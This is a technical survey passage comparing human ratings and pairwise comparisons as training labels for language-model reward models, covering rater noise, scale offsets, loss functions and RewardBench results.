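In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons lead to the same conclusion. They took 500 pairs of responses from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. Thirteen crowd workers rated the responses singly from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three. They turned the ratings into preferences by checking which response in each pair had the higher score.

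| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons favor the same response | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one of them gives a tie | 45.0% |
| They favor opposite responses | 14.2% |

The paper's main result is that the two methods disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs. Three-quarters of those disagreements involved a tie under only one method, so the methods picked opposite winners on only about 15 percent of all pairs. When both methods named a winner, they named the same one about two-thirds of the time. The relationship is still weak, because the methods matched on 40.6 percent of pairs, and two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties and wins would match on about 33 percent.

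The study can't show how much of this comes from the method, because different people did the rating and the comparing, and people disagreed within each method too. A fourth worker's comparison matched the majority of the other three only 62.7 percent of the time, even when a tie on just one side counted as half a match. All the responses came from one model, so many pairs were close in quality. But seeing two responses together seems to change how people grade. When Bansal and colleagues had workers rate both responses in a pair side by side, the resulting preferences disagreed with those from single ratings in 58 percent of cases.

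The choice between ratings and comparisons also affects which reward model looks better. The researchers trained one model on ratings and another on comparisons, both made by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When human judges compared the picked responses with those of a reference model, they preferred the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1 percent of the time and the rating-trained model's picks 39.2 percent, up from 33.9 percent without selection. When judges gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage, gaining about 4 points while the rating-trained model gained 5. A test made of comparisons may therefore favor models trained on comparisons.

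### How much noise can a rating afford?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, showed that people's ratings of two items don't necessarily contain all the information in a direct comparison, even though the ratings can be used to work out which item is higher. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers for each. They randomly assigned workers either to enter numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into choices to compare error rates.

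| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
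| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Workers who compared made fewer errors and finished sooner in every task, although they may have saved part of that time by giving only one answer for each pair. The tagline and search result tasks are the most like judging a chatbot's responses. These two tasks have no correct answers, so the table shows how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing reduced disagreement by only 2 percentage points in one task and 5 in the other.

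Lower noise alone doesn't make comparisons better than ratings, because each comparison gives only one bit. Suppose workers provide n labels, spread evenly over d items. If ratings have noise with standard deviation σ_c, the average squared error per item is dσ_c²/n. For comparisons with noise σ_o, Shah and colleagues prove that the error lies between two multiples of dσ_o²/n. The multiples depend on how widely the items' quality varies relative to the noise. Both methods' errors scale with d/n, so which method is better depends on their relative noise rather than the number of labels. However, the two multiples are far apart, and even in the most favorable case the theorem guarantees lower error for comparisons only when σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c.

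Suppose two responses differ by one point, and each person's impression of a response has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.28 points. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with one unit of log-odds per point. Fifty ratings of each response estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.26 points, and about 77 comparisons estimate it equally precisely. The comparisons require fewer labels than the 100 ratings, but people must read 154 responses instead of 100.

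If the gap is three points, it takes about 336 comparisons to match those 100 ratings, because 95 percent of people pick the same response and most labels add little information. The ratings also estimate the midpoint, with a standard error of 0.13, whereas comparisons between the two responses can't estimate it, however many are collected.

The experiments of Shah and colleagues don't test this last advantage. For three tasks with known answers, they estimated the true values from five workers' comparisons and from five workers' ratings. Comparisons gave much smaller squared errors for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat smaller ones for piano notes, while ratings gave very slightly smaller ones for spelling. But before measuring the errors, they rescaled both the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1. This supplied the zero and the unit from outside the workers' judgments,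 which a developer can't do for prompts whose quality nobody knows.

### Raters with their own scales

The noise discussed so far is random, but a lenient or strict rater makes the same error every time. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, one prompt's two responses deserve 8 and 7 and another's deserve 5 and 4. A strict rater grades the first pair and takes two points off each score, while a lenient rater grades the second pair and adds two points to each.

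| | First prompt, better | First prompt, worse | Second prompt, better | Second prompt, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved ratings | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Ratings given | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Given ratings, standardized per rater | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Standardized, if both raters grade everything | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |

The gap within each prompt is still one point, so a comparison would give the same result. But the second prompt's responses now look better than the first's. The usual fix is to standardize each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. *ELQA* (2022), which introduces a collection of questions and answers about English, does this because some raters are more generous than others even when they rank the answers the same way.

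Whether standardizing works depends on which responses each rater grades. If both raters grade all four responses, their standardized scores are identical and the order is correct. If each rater sees only one prompt, standardizing removes the difference in quality along with the difference in strictness. Every prompt then has a midpoint of zero, a convention that a developer could have imposed on comparisons without collecting any ratings. The unit is lost too, because a pair that deserved 9 and 2 would also become 1 and −1.

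Most projects fall between these cases. If a rater grades 20 randomly chosen responses whose quality has a standard deviation of 1.27, as helpfulness does in HelpSteer2, the average quality of the batch varies by about 0.28 points by chance. Standardizing removes differences in strictness between raters but adds this chance variation, so it is worthwhile only if strictness varies more. It raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28 among Kreutzer and colleagues' students, who worked from a shared pool of translations. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), standardizing changed which translation systems ranked highest. John Langford, a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, found that it significantly harmed paper reviews, where each reviewer sees only a few papers.

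Differences in raters' strictness can affect scores more than differences in what they are rating. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyzes how trainers scored recordings of an AI agent over successive two-week periods. Changes from one batch to the next, including any change in the agent, explained 1.4 percent of the variation in scores. Adding the trainer's identity raised this to 16.2 percent. The trainers differed mainly on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether an event had occurred, such as the video freezing. Subtracting one number per rater wouldn't correct for that. More checkboxes might help. HelpSteer2's annotators ticked boxes for faults such as incorrect or missing information, in addition to giving grades.

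Translation researchers often have the same raters score all the translations of a document. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this design because it makes system rankings more stable. HelpSteer2 did something similar with its pairs of responses. For a reward model, this keeps the raters' strictness from affecting the difference between a pair's two scores, but strictness still shifts their midpoint. Averaging the scores of three randomly assigned raters cuts the resulting error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, compared with using one rater. Correcting for strictness directly requires different raters to score some of the same items, and *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends sending part of every batch to two raters.

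Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, study what can be learned from ratings when raters' scales differ in arbitrary ways, assuming only that each rater gives better items higher scores. In the hardest case, two raters grade one item each, assigned at random. No deterministic rule for choosing the better item from the two scores can always beat a coin toss, but a randomized rule can. It picks the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the difference D between the scores, for instance w = D/(1 + D).

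Suppose a lenient rater would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, and a strict rater would give them 0.3 and 0.2. If the lenient rater scores the better item and the strict rater scores the worse one, the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the rule is right with probability 0.71. If they swap items, the better item gets 0.3 and the worse one 0.8, and the rule is right with probability 0.33. The average is 0.52. The rule works because the scores differ more when the better item has the higher score, which follows from each rater ordering the items correctly.

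This refutes the common belief that only the rankings in such scores are informative, but two percentage points is a small gain. An anchor is useful only if raters use at least roughly similar scales. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowd work from their claims, because people who spend little time on each answer may give ratings that contradict their own rankings.

### Counting the labels

Few projects publish what they paid for annotation. Bansal and colleagues paid $18 an hour and spent about $1,000 on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons, about 17 cents per judgment. At that rate, HelpSteer2's estimated 128,000 annotations would have cost about $21,000. The actual cost was probably higher, because HelpSteer2's responses were much longer and each needed five grades.

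Comparing isn't always faster than rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate an image caption and were not significantly faster at comparing. Song and colleagues estimate that picking the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking errors in translations one at a time, but much of that saving presumably comes from not marking errors.

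The number of comparisons needed depends on whether scores must be comparable across prompts. Rating n responses once takes n labels, whichever prompts they belong to. Putting all n on a common scale through comparisons takes at least n − 1 pairs, because every response must be linked to every other, directly or through other responses. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Comparing the two responses to each prompt would take 10,681 labels, half as many as rating every response once, but would leave a separate unknown constant in the scores for each prompt. Linking the prompts would take at least 10,680 more comparisons, between responses to different prompts, for a total of 21,361 labels, one fewer than rating every response.

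Even that count understates how many comparisons are needed, because a single choice can't give a finite estimate of a gap. When the true gap is one unit, it takes about 20 choices to estimate it with a standard error of 0.5. Across a chain of 100 such links between two prompts, the standard error grows to 5, which is too large for a filter to use. More links between prompts would reduce the error. In Shah and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the total error grows with the cube of the number of items when a single link joins two large groups, but only with the square when links are well spread. A rating places its response directly on the scale, so its error doesn't depend on a chain of other prompts.

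## Do models trained on ratings rank responses as well as models trained on comparisons?

If training on ratings makes a reward model worse at ranking responses to the same prompt, developers have to weigh that loss against the benefit of a common scale. The loss was hard to measure when public data sets contained either ratings or comparisons but not both, because two models could differ just because they were trained on different prompts. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues released comparisons of the same pairs of responses that HelpSteer2's annotators had rated, and trained both kinds of reward model from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

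### Two labels for each pair

Annotators graded both responses to a prompt and then compared them on a six-point scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero, which was meant to make annotators look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. They could also choose "neither response is valid" if both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Three to five people labeled each pair.

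For each pair, the researchers averaged the three preferences that agreed most and rounded the result. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even these three differed by more than two steps. They also dropped the 22 percent of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair labeled −1, −1 and 1. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after the first two filters and 0.878 after the near-zero pairs were removed. For HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, it rose from 0.465 initially to 0.791. These figures are weak evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate, because the last preference filter removed pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, and the ratings had no such filter. The two kappas were close before filtering, and kappas from scales with different levels are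 only roughly comparable.

The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. Ratings and comparisons agreed far less in Bansal and colleagues' study, where different people did the rating and the comparing. Here, the annotators had just graded both responses when they compared them, and would have wanted to be consistent. Even so, the comparisons added information that the ratings lacked, since annotators often preferred one of two responses with equal ratings.

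### Using the strength of a preference

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference. Wang and colleagues compared it with two losses that also use the strength, m, which is 1, 2 or 3. If Δ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the three losses are

regular: −log σ(Δ)

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m log σ(Δ).

The margin loss comes from the paper on Meta's Llama 2 models. It treats a lead of m the way the regular loss treats a tie, so a much better response's score has to be well ahead before the loss becomes small. The scaled loss, which was new, has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the training data three times.

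| Score gap Δ | Strength m | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model gets the order right, but its margin loss is higher than the regular loss for getting the order wrong by one unit (1.31). The researchers suspect that such penalties can push a model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss is highest where the model confidently contradicts a strong preference.

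All three losses depend only on the gap, so none of them fixes the prompt offset. The margin and scaled losses do change the unit. Suppose that, for a certain kind of pair, half the raters call the first response much better and the other half call the second slightly better. The regular loss is lowest at a gap of 0, because people are evenly split. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of 1, and the scaled loss at ln 3, or about 1.1. A gap from either of these two losses therefore mixes how often people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it, so we can't read it as log-odds. The values 1, 2 and 3 are a convention, since nobody has shown that "much better" is three times as much as "slightly better".

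### How large are the differences on RewardBench?

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, regular loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best model trained on ratings alone scores 0.3 points higher than the best trained on comparisons alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of label matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it. Training on ratings and then on comparisons did better than training on either alone, but the reverse order did not, scoring 92.2.

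These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of tasks alone, and the 0.3-point lead could easily be chance. The 1.5-point gap between helpfulness ratings and the regular loss is harder to dismiss, but the researchers reported each model's highest RewardBench score across three learning rates and up to four saved versions from each run.

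The model with five attributes had even more help, because they chose the weights for combining its outputs into one reward by searching for the best RewardBench score. They tried every weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations. The model still scored below the one that predicts only helpfulness. For the last row of the table, they tried nearly thirty extrapolation factors before settling on 1.52, so I would not rely much on the final 0.4 points.

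The training data weren't perfectly matched either. The regression models were trained on both responses to about 10,000 prompts, including pairs left out of the comparison models' training data because annotators had disagreed or had no clear preference. Some of this imbalance is inherent in the labels, because a pair of equally good responses provides two usable ratings but can't be used in a loss that requires one response to be preferred.

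### Smaller models

In one study of smaller language models, reward models trained on ratings usually scored higher than those trained on comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports on reward models trained from 40 language models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, once on HelpSteer2's ratings and once on its comparisons. The rating-trained version scored higher on RewardBench in 37 of the 40 cases, and the average advantage across all 40 was 13 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 83.2 with ratings and 68.7 with comparisons. The researchers chose the attribute weights on separate validation data, so tuning on the benchmark can't explain the gap.

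Many of the comparison-trained models hardly learned anything, which explains part of the gap. Falcon3-10B scored 85.9 with ratings but 57.7 with comparisons, on a test where guessing gives 50. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with comparisons. They used only the regular comparison loss, which uses one bit from each pair, while the regression model had ten grades for the same two responses. They also suggest that the gap shrinks for stronger language models, which would fit the near tie at 70 billion parameters, but their scores support this only weakly. Of the two strong models they name, Qwen2.5-7B has a gap of 10 points and Gemma 2 9B has an above-average gap of 16.

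The gap was small or absent in a more closely matched experiment. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained both kinds of model on the same 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs and gave each method 24 attempts to find good training settings. With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, both methods predicted about 75 percent of held-out preferences correctly. With 0.6 billion parameters, training on comparisons gave 74.4 percent and training on ratings gave 71.8 percent. The models trained on comparisons may have had a slight advantage because the test also consisted of comparisons. The result still suggests that the large gaps in the 40-model study came mostly from unstable training and the amount of data.

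### Newer benchmarks

The RewardBench scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, say the benchmark is no longer relevant for top reward models because the best ones score above 95 percent and some tasks contain cues that reveal the right answer. In some math tasks, for instance, the right answer is in a box and the wrong one follows a heading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of the language models trained on their rewards.

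*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most tasks, the reward model has to score the one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25 percent. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original.

In the paper's standings, the top model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on comparisons and scored 84.1. URM, a model of the same size trained on ratings, scored 73.9, close to two other comparison-trained models built on Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier Skywork model scored 73.1, and one that Malik and colleagues trained scored 72.8. At 27 billion parameters, a model based on quantile regression, which predicts several points of a distribution instead of its average, scored 76.7, and a comparison-trained Skywork model scored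 75.8. The 11-point gap between the two Skywork generations is much larger than any gap between ratings and comparisons at a similar level of development. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the standings can't isolate the effect of the labels, but they contain no evidence that training on ratings makes a model rank badly.

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in best-of-n sampling, but they are less reliable for reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses the models picked from 16 candidates. In reinforcement learning experiments with 17 reward models, training with those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and results were worse when the reward model and the language model started from versions of Llama 3.1 with different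 fine-tuning.

But RewardBench 2, like its predecessor, never compares responses to different prompts. One of its six categories, Ties, uses score gaps as well as rankings. The Ties questions have several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model's result depends on whether it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Adding 40 to all the scores for one question, or doubling them, would not affect whether a model meets either condition.

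### Testing scores across prompts

To detect a wrong prompt offset, a developer needs an outside measure of quality that is comparable across prompts. The developer could have people rate several responses to each of many prompts, one response at a time, with each rater grading a random mix of prompts. The developer would need to keep these ratings out of training, then correlate them with the reward model's scores, both across all responses and separately within each prompt. If the correlation is strong within prompts but weak overall, the offsets are probably wrong.

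The responses to prompts A and B have true quality 4, 3, 1 and 0. The test gives the following results for the three reward models.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation over all four responses | Average quality of top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal true quality | 100% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Each pair centered on zero | 100% | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| A and B the wrong way round | 100% | −0.8 | 0.5 |

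Wang and colleagues offer a simpler sign that scores from comparison-trained models can't be judged in isolation. In their best model, a RewardBench response that scores −15 is equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. But a perfectly anchored model would also have a score with even odds, near the middle of its range, because a mediocre response beats bad ones and loses to good ones. Only a comparison with ratings can distinguish an anchored model from an unanchored one.

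*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) correlated scores with ratings on two data sets that had several rated responses to each instruction, and found higher correlations for more consistent reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a test closer to what developers do when they filter data. They pooled four responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, and averaged the human helpfulness ratings of those responses. Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

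The paper's figures imply that the three released reward models trained on ratings scored slightly higher (3.28 to 3.33) than the three trained on comparisons (3.20 to 3.27). However, two of the rating-trained models had HelpSteer ratings in their training data, which may have taught them grading patterns specific to this test.

The models that the researchers trained themselves give a fairer comparison. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods predicted preferences about equally well, but the responses chosen by the rating-trained model were rated 0.18 points higher on average than those chosen by the Bradley-Terry model (95 percent interval 0.12 to 0.24). That is about a fifth of the difference in average rating between random and perfect selection, and a within-prompt benchmark would not have shown it.

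To find out whether the advantage came from the prompts' average ratings, they split the squared error in two. If e1 and e2 are the errors in a pair's two scores, then

(e1² + e2²)/2 = ((e1 + e2)/2)² + ((e1 − e2)/2)².

The first term on the right is the error in the midpoint, and the second comes from the error in the gap. A prompt offset affects only the first. The same split works for larger groups, with the group's average in place of the midpoint. The researchers trained three models on HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each: one on the full loss, one without the term for the average, and one with the averages shuffled among prompts.

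On 1,123 new prompts, the model trained without averages ranked slightly more pairs correctly than the one trained on the full loss (76.1 percent against 75.3). But the responses it selected had ratings 0.12 points lower on average. Shuffling the averages lowered the ratings of the selected responses by 0.11 points. Results were similar for models with 0.6 billion parameters. Anyone choosing between the first two models by their accuracy within prompts would have picked the one that was worse at filtering.

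For filtering, errors in comparing responses to different prompts also seem to matter more than errors in ranking responses to the same prompt. If each of the six released models kept its ranking within every prompt, but someone who knew the ratings chose how many responses to take from each prompt, the average rating of the selected set would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points, to within 0.04 to 0.06 points of the maximum. Some of that improvement can't be achieved in practice, because a single annotator graded each response and the calculation also uses the errors in those grades.

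Training on ratings doesn't remove all the arbitrary differences in scores between prompts. In HelpSteer2's training data, only about 2 percent of the variation in human helpfulness ratings is between prompts, so two responses to the same prompt get ratings hardly more alike than responses to different prompts. The human share is also close to zero on the validation prompts, but there the share for model scores was 34 to 57 percent for the three models trained on ratings and 45 to 64 percent for the three trained on comparisons.

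This may be partly because annotators graded a prompt's two responses in sequence, which could have led them to exaggerate the contrast. In HelpSteer, which didn't use this procedure, 26 percent of the variation in the validation ratings lies between prompts. But the two data sets also used different annotators and language models, so the grading procedure may not be the reason.

Prompt length shows the problem more directly. All 17 released reward models in one check scored responses lower on average when the prompt was in the longer half of HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts. Human ratings barely differed between the halves, and for 10 of the models the drop in scores was clearly larger than the drop in human ratings.

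An absolute threshold, the main practical benefit that Wang and colleagues claim for rating-trained models, needs checking on new data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set each model's threshold to keep 30 percent of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. The thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of the responses to the other half, but five of the six kept 46 to 60 percent of the HelpSteer2 responses, even though the average human rating is about the same in both data sets. HelpSteer2's annotators may have been stricter, in which case its responses were better and it was correct to keep more of them.

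## What is gained by training on ratings and comparisons together?

Comparisons are much more plentiful than good ratings. Zhang and colleagues could train on 400,000 comparisons from one public collection, while HelpSteer2 has ratings for about 21,000 responses. A developer who wants scores that can be compared across prompts might therefore use comparisons to learn the score gaps between responses to the same prompt, and use ratings only to align the scores of different prompts. The simplest way is to train on the sum of a pairwise loss and a pointwise loss.

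### One rating for each prompt

Suppose annotators have compared two responses to a prompt x, and someone has given one of the two, y, a rating R. The combined loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) + λ(r(x,y) − R)²,

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the rating. The pairwise term depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the pointwise term depends only on the score of y. The model can therefore minimize both at once. It gives y the score R and places the other response above or below it by the gap that best fits the comparisons.

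In the example of prompts A and B, 73 percent of annotators prefer the better response in each pair, so both gaps are 1. If a rater gives the better response to A a 4 and the better response to B a 1, the four scores are 4, 3, 1 and 0, which match the true qualities. Adding a prompt offset C(x) to these scores would now raise the loss by λC(x)². One rating per prompt is enough to fix the offset, however small λ is, although a tiny λ may require a lot of training.

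Training on ratings and comparisons together saves labels when a developer already has the comparisons, or when each prompt has many responses, since one rating then fixes the offset for all of them. With two responses per prompt and no existing comparisons, it saves none, because one comparison and one rating are as many labels as two ratings. The offset is also less precise. If single ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the error in the pair's midpoint has a standard deviation of one point with one rating and 0.7 points with two. A network may also apply what it learns from rated prompts to unrated ones, though the loss doesn't guarantee it.

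A less obvious problem is that comparisons measure gaps in log-odds, while ratings are in points. Suppose careful annotators pick the better response 95 percent of the time, even though it is only one point better. The fitted gap is then 2.9. Suppose also that the developer has ratings for A's better response and B's worse one.

| | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
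| True quality | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores if the fitted gap is 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores if the fitted gap is 2.9 | 4 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0 |

In the last row, B's better response outranks A's worse one, even though both ratings are accurate and the comparisons are fully consistent. The mismatch between the units has caused an error in the prompt offsets.

Rating both responses prevents this, but then the two kinds of label pull the gap in different directions. Let g and m be the gap and midpoint of the scores, and G and M those of the ratings. The two squared errors add up to

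2(m − M)² + (g − G)²/2.

The pairwise term doesn't depend on the midpoint m, so the best midpoint is M for any λ. The best gap g is a compromise that satisfies σ(g) − p = λ(G − g), where p is the share of annotators who prefer the better response. With p = 0.95 and G = 1, the gap is 2.64 for λ = 0.01, 1.85 for λ = 0.1 and 1.18 for λ = 1. The prompts keep their correct relative positions, but the gap between two responses can't be read as either rating points or log-odds.

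A developer can remove the conflict in this example by multiplying the gap by a trainable factor k inside the logistic function. With k = 2.9, a gap of one point fits both the ratings and the comparisons. But a single k works for the whole data set only if a one-point gap corresponds to the same log-odds on every subject, and people may agree more readily on some subjects than on others.

### Search results and image quality

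Search engineers had the same problem, with a query in place of the prompt and documents in place of the responses. Ordering the results requires only relative scores within a query, but the price of an advertisement also depends on the predicted probability of a click. Sculley (2010) combined a regression loss with a ranking loss and found that the combination often did as well on each task as the better of the two losses alone. When clicks were rare, adding the ranking loss could improve the regression because it supplied more information.

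*Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of combining the losses. The table shows the results on Istella, a public data set whose documents have relevance labels from 0 to 4. NDCG@10 measures how well the ten highest-scoring documents are ordered, with a maximum of 1.

| Training | NDCG@10 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression loss only | 0.679 | 0.124 |
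| Ranking loss only | 0.698 | about 17 million |
| Weighted sum of the two | 0.684 | 0.278 |
| Two output layers, one for each loss | 0.691 | 0.149 |
| Ranking loss with an imaginary document scored zero | 0.699 | 0.135 |

The ranking loss ordered documents better than regression did, but its score values did not match the labels. In the version with two output layers, the regression layer gives the final scores, and the ranking layer is used only during training, to improve the shared network. The weighted sum did surprisingly badly. Judging from the mix of labels in the data set, giving every document the average label would give a squared error of about 0.25.

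*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) explains why a weighted sum of a pointwise loss and a ranking loss can fail. Suppose users click one document with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4. The pointwise loss for clicks is lowest when each score equals the log-odds of a click, which puts the two scores 1.8 apart. The usual ranking loss for lists is lowest when the exponentials of the scores are proportional to the click probabilities, which puts them 0.7 apart. The paper therefore applies the ranking loss to the predicted probabilities instead of the raw scores, so that the same scores minimize both losses. On YouTube's search engine, this improved both the ranking and the click predictions.

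Image quality research is closer to reward modeling, because its labels also come from people's judgments. Viewers usually compare distorted versions of one picture, so each picture's scores have their own free constant. *The relation between MOS and pairwise comparisons* compares average ratings (mean opinion scores, or MOS) with scores fitted to comparisons. The relationship was close to a straight line, but the line differed from picture to picture. Adding comparisons between different pictures made the relationship more uniform across pictures. This suggests that one conversion factor may not be enough for a whole data set of prompts.

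*From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) fits ratings and comparisons with a single probabilistic model, which also makes it possible to merge data sets that different laboratories collected in different ways. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), viewers first rate how much worse each image looks than the original, from 0 to −3, and then compare only the pairs that the ratings left ambiguous. The comparisons refine the order within a rating level but can't change the order between levels. Annotators of chatbot responses could work the same way, because they often prefer one of two responses with equal ratings, and a comparison adds the most information for those pairs.

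### When "chosen" means "correct"

A pointwise term doesn't have to use a rating scale. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, trained a reward model called Eurus-RM-7B partly on UltraInteract, their collection of problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the researchers determined which was which from known solutions. For these pairs they used the loss

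−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) − log σ(r(x, chosen)) − log σ(−r(x, rejected)).

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The two added pointwise terms push the correct answer's score above zero and the incorrect answer's score below zero, as in a classifier that labels each answer separately.

When Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization, the implied rewards of correct answers fell below zero, and those of incorrect answers fell further. The model averaged 44.5 on their tests. Two other methods kept the rewards of correct answers positive, and their models averaged 48.1 and 48.8. Three methods are too few to establish that the sign of the reward caused the difference, but the researchers tried the added terms in a reward model because of this pattern.

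| Loss on UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench average | Reasoning | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 82.4 | 87.0 | 65.3 |
| Without the added terms | 78.3 | 77.5 | 59.9 |
| Without the Bradley-Terry term | 80.8 | 84.2 | 58.5 |

The added terms raised the reasoning score by 9.5 points. The Bradley-Terry term also helped, most clearly on the hard chat questions. On two other benchmarks, AutoJ and MT-Bench, the three versions scored within 1.2 points of one another, so the gain may be specific to the kinds of tasks in RewardBench. A RewardBench score also doesn't show whether zero means the same thing on every prompt. The rewards during training are better evidence on this point. With the Bradley-Terry loss alone, incorrect answers had positive rewards most of the time, and with the added terms they had negative ones.

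With UltraInteract, the anchor adds information because comparisons within a prompt cannot reveal what correct answers to different problems have in common. Every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, so all pairs have the same midpoint in correctness.

Pairs A and B have different midpoints, and "chosen" means only that an annotator preferred one response to the other. If we apply the same loss to these pairs, with 73 percent agreement, it is lowest when the better response in each pair scores about 0.68 and the worse one about −0.68. A's worse response, of quality 3, then scores below zero, while B's better response, of quality 1, scores above zero. The added terms set every pair's midpoint to zero. They also widen the gap between the two scores from 1 to about 1.37, so it no longer equals the log-odds.

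Yuan and colleagues applied the added terms only to UltraInteract and trained on ordinary preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, whereas Sun and colleagues train classifiers on the winners and losers of ordinary comparisons. With ratings, a developer could use the full loss more widely. Yan and colleagues derive nearly the same formula by adding to each query an imaginary document with a score of zero and a relevance label that the developer chooses. Documents with higher labels count as positive and those with lower labels as negative. If the developer chooses a rating of 2.5 as that label, both of A's responses count as positive and both of B's as negative, which is information that the preference labels lacked.

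Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that the Eurus loss consistently did worse than plain Bradley-Terry training on ordinary preferences. They generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts, used ArmoRM's scores as the true preferences, and trained reward models from four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 51,000 pairs. They tested the reward models on new pairs from familiar sources, on new prompts, on responses from new language models, and on new prompts answered by new language models.

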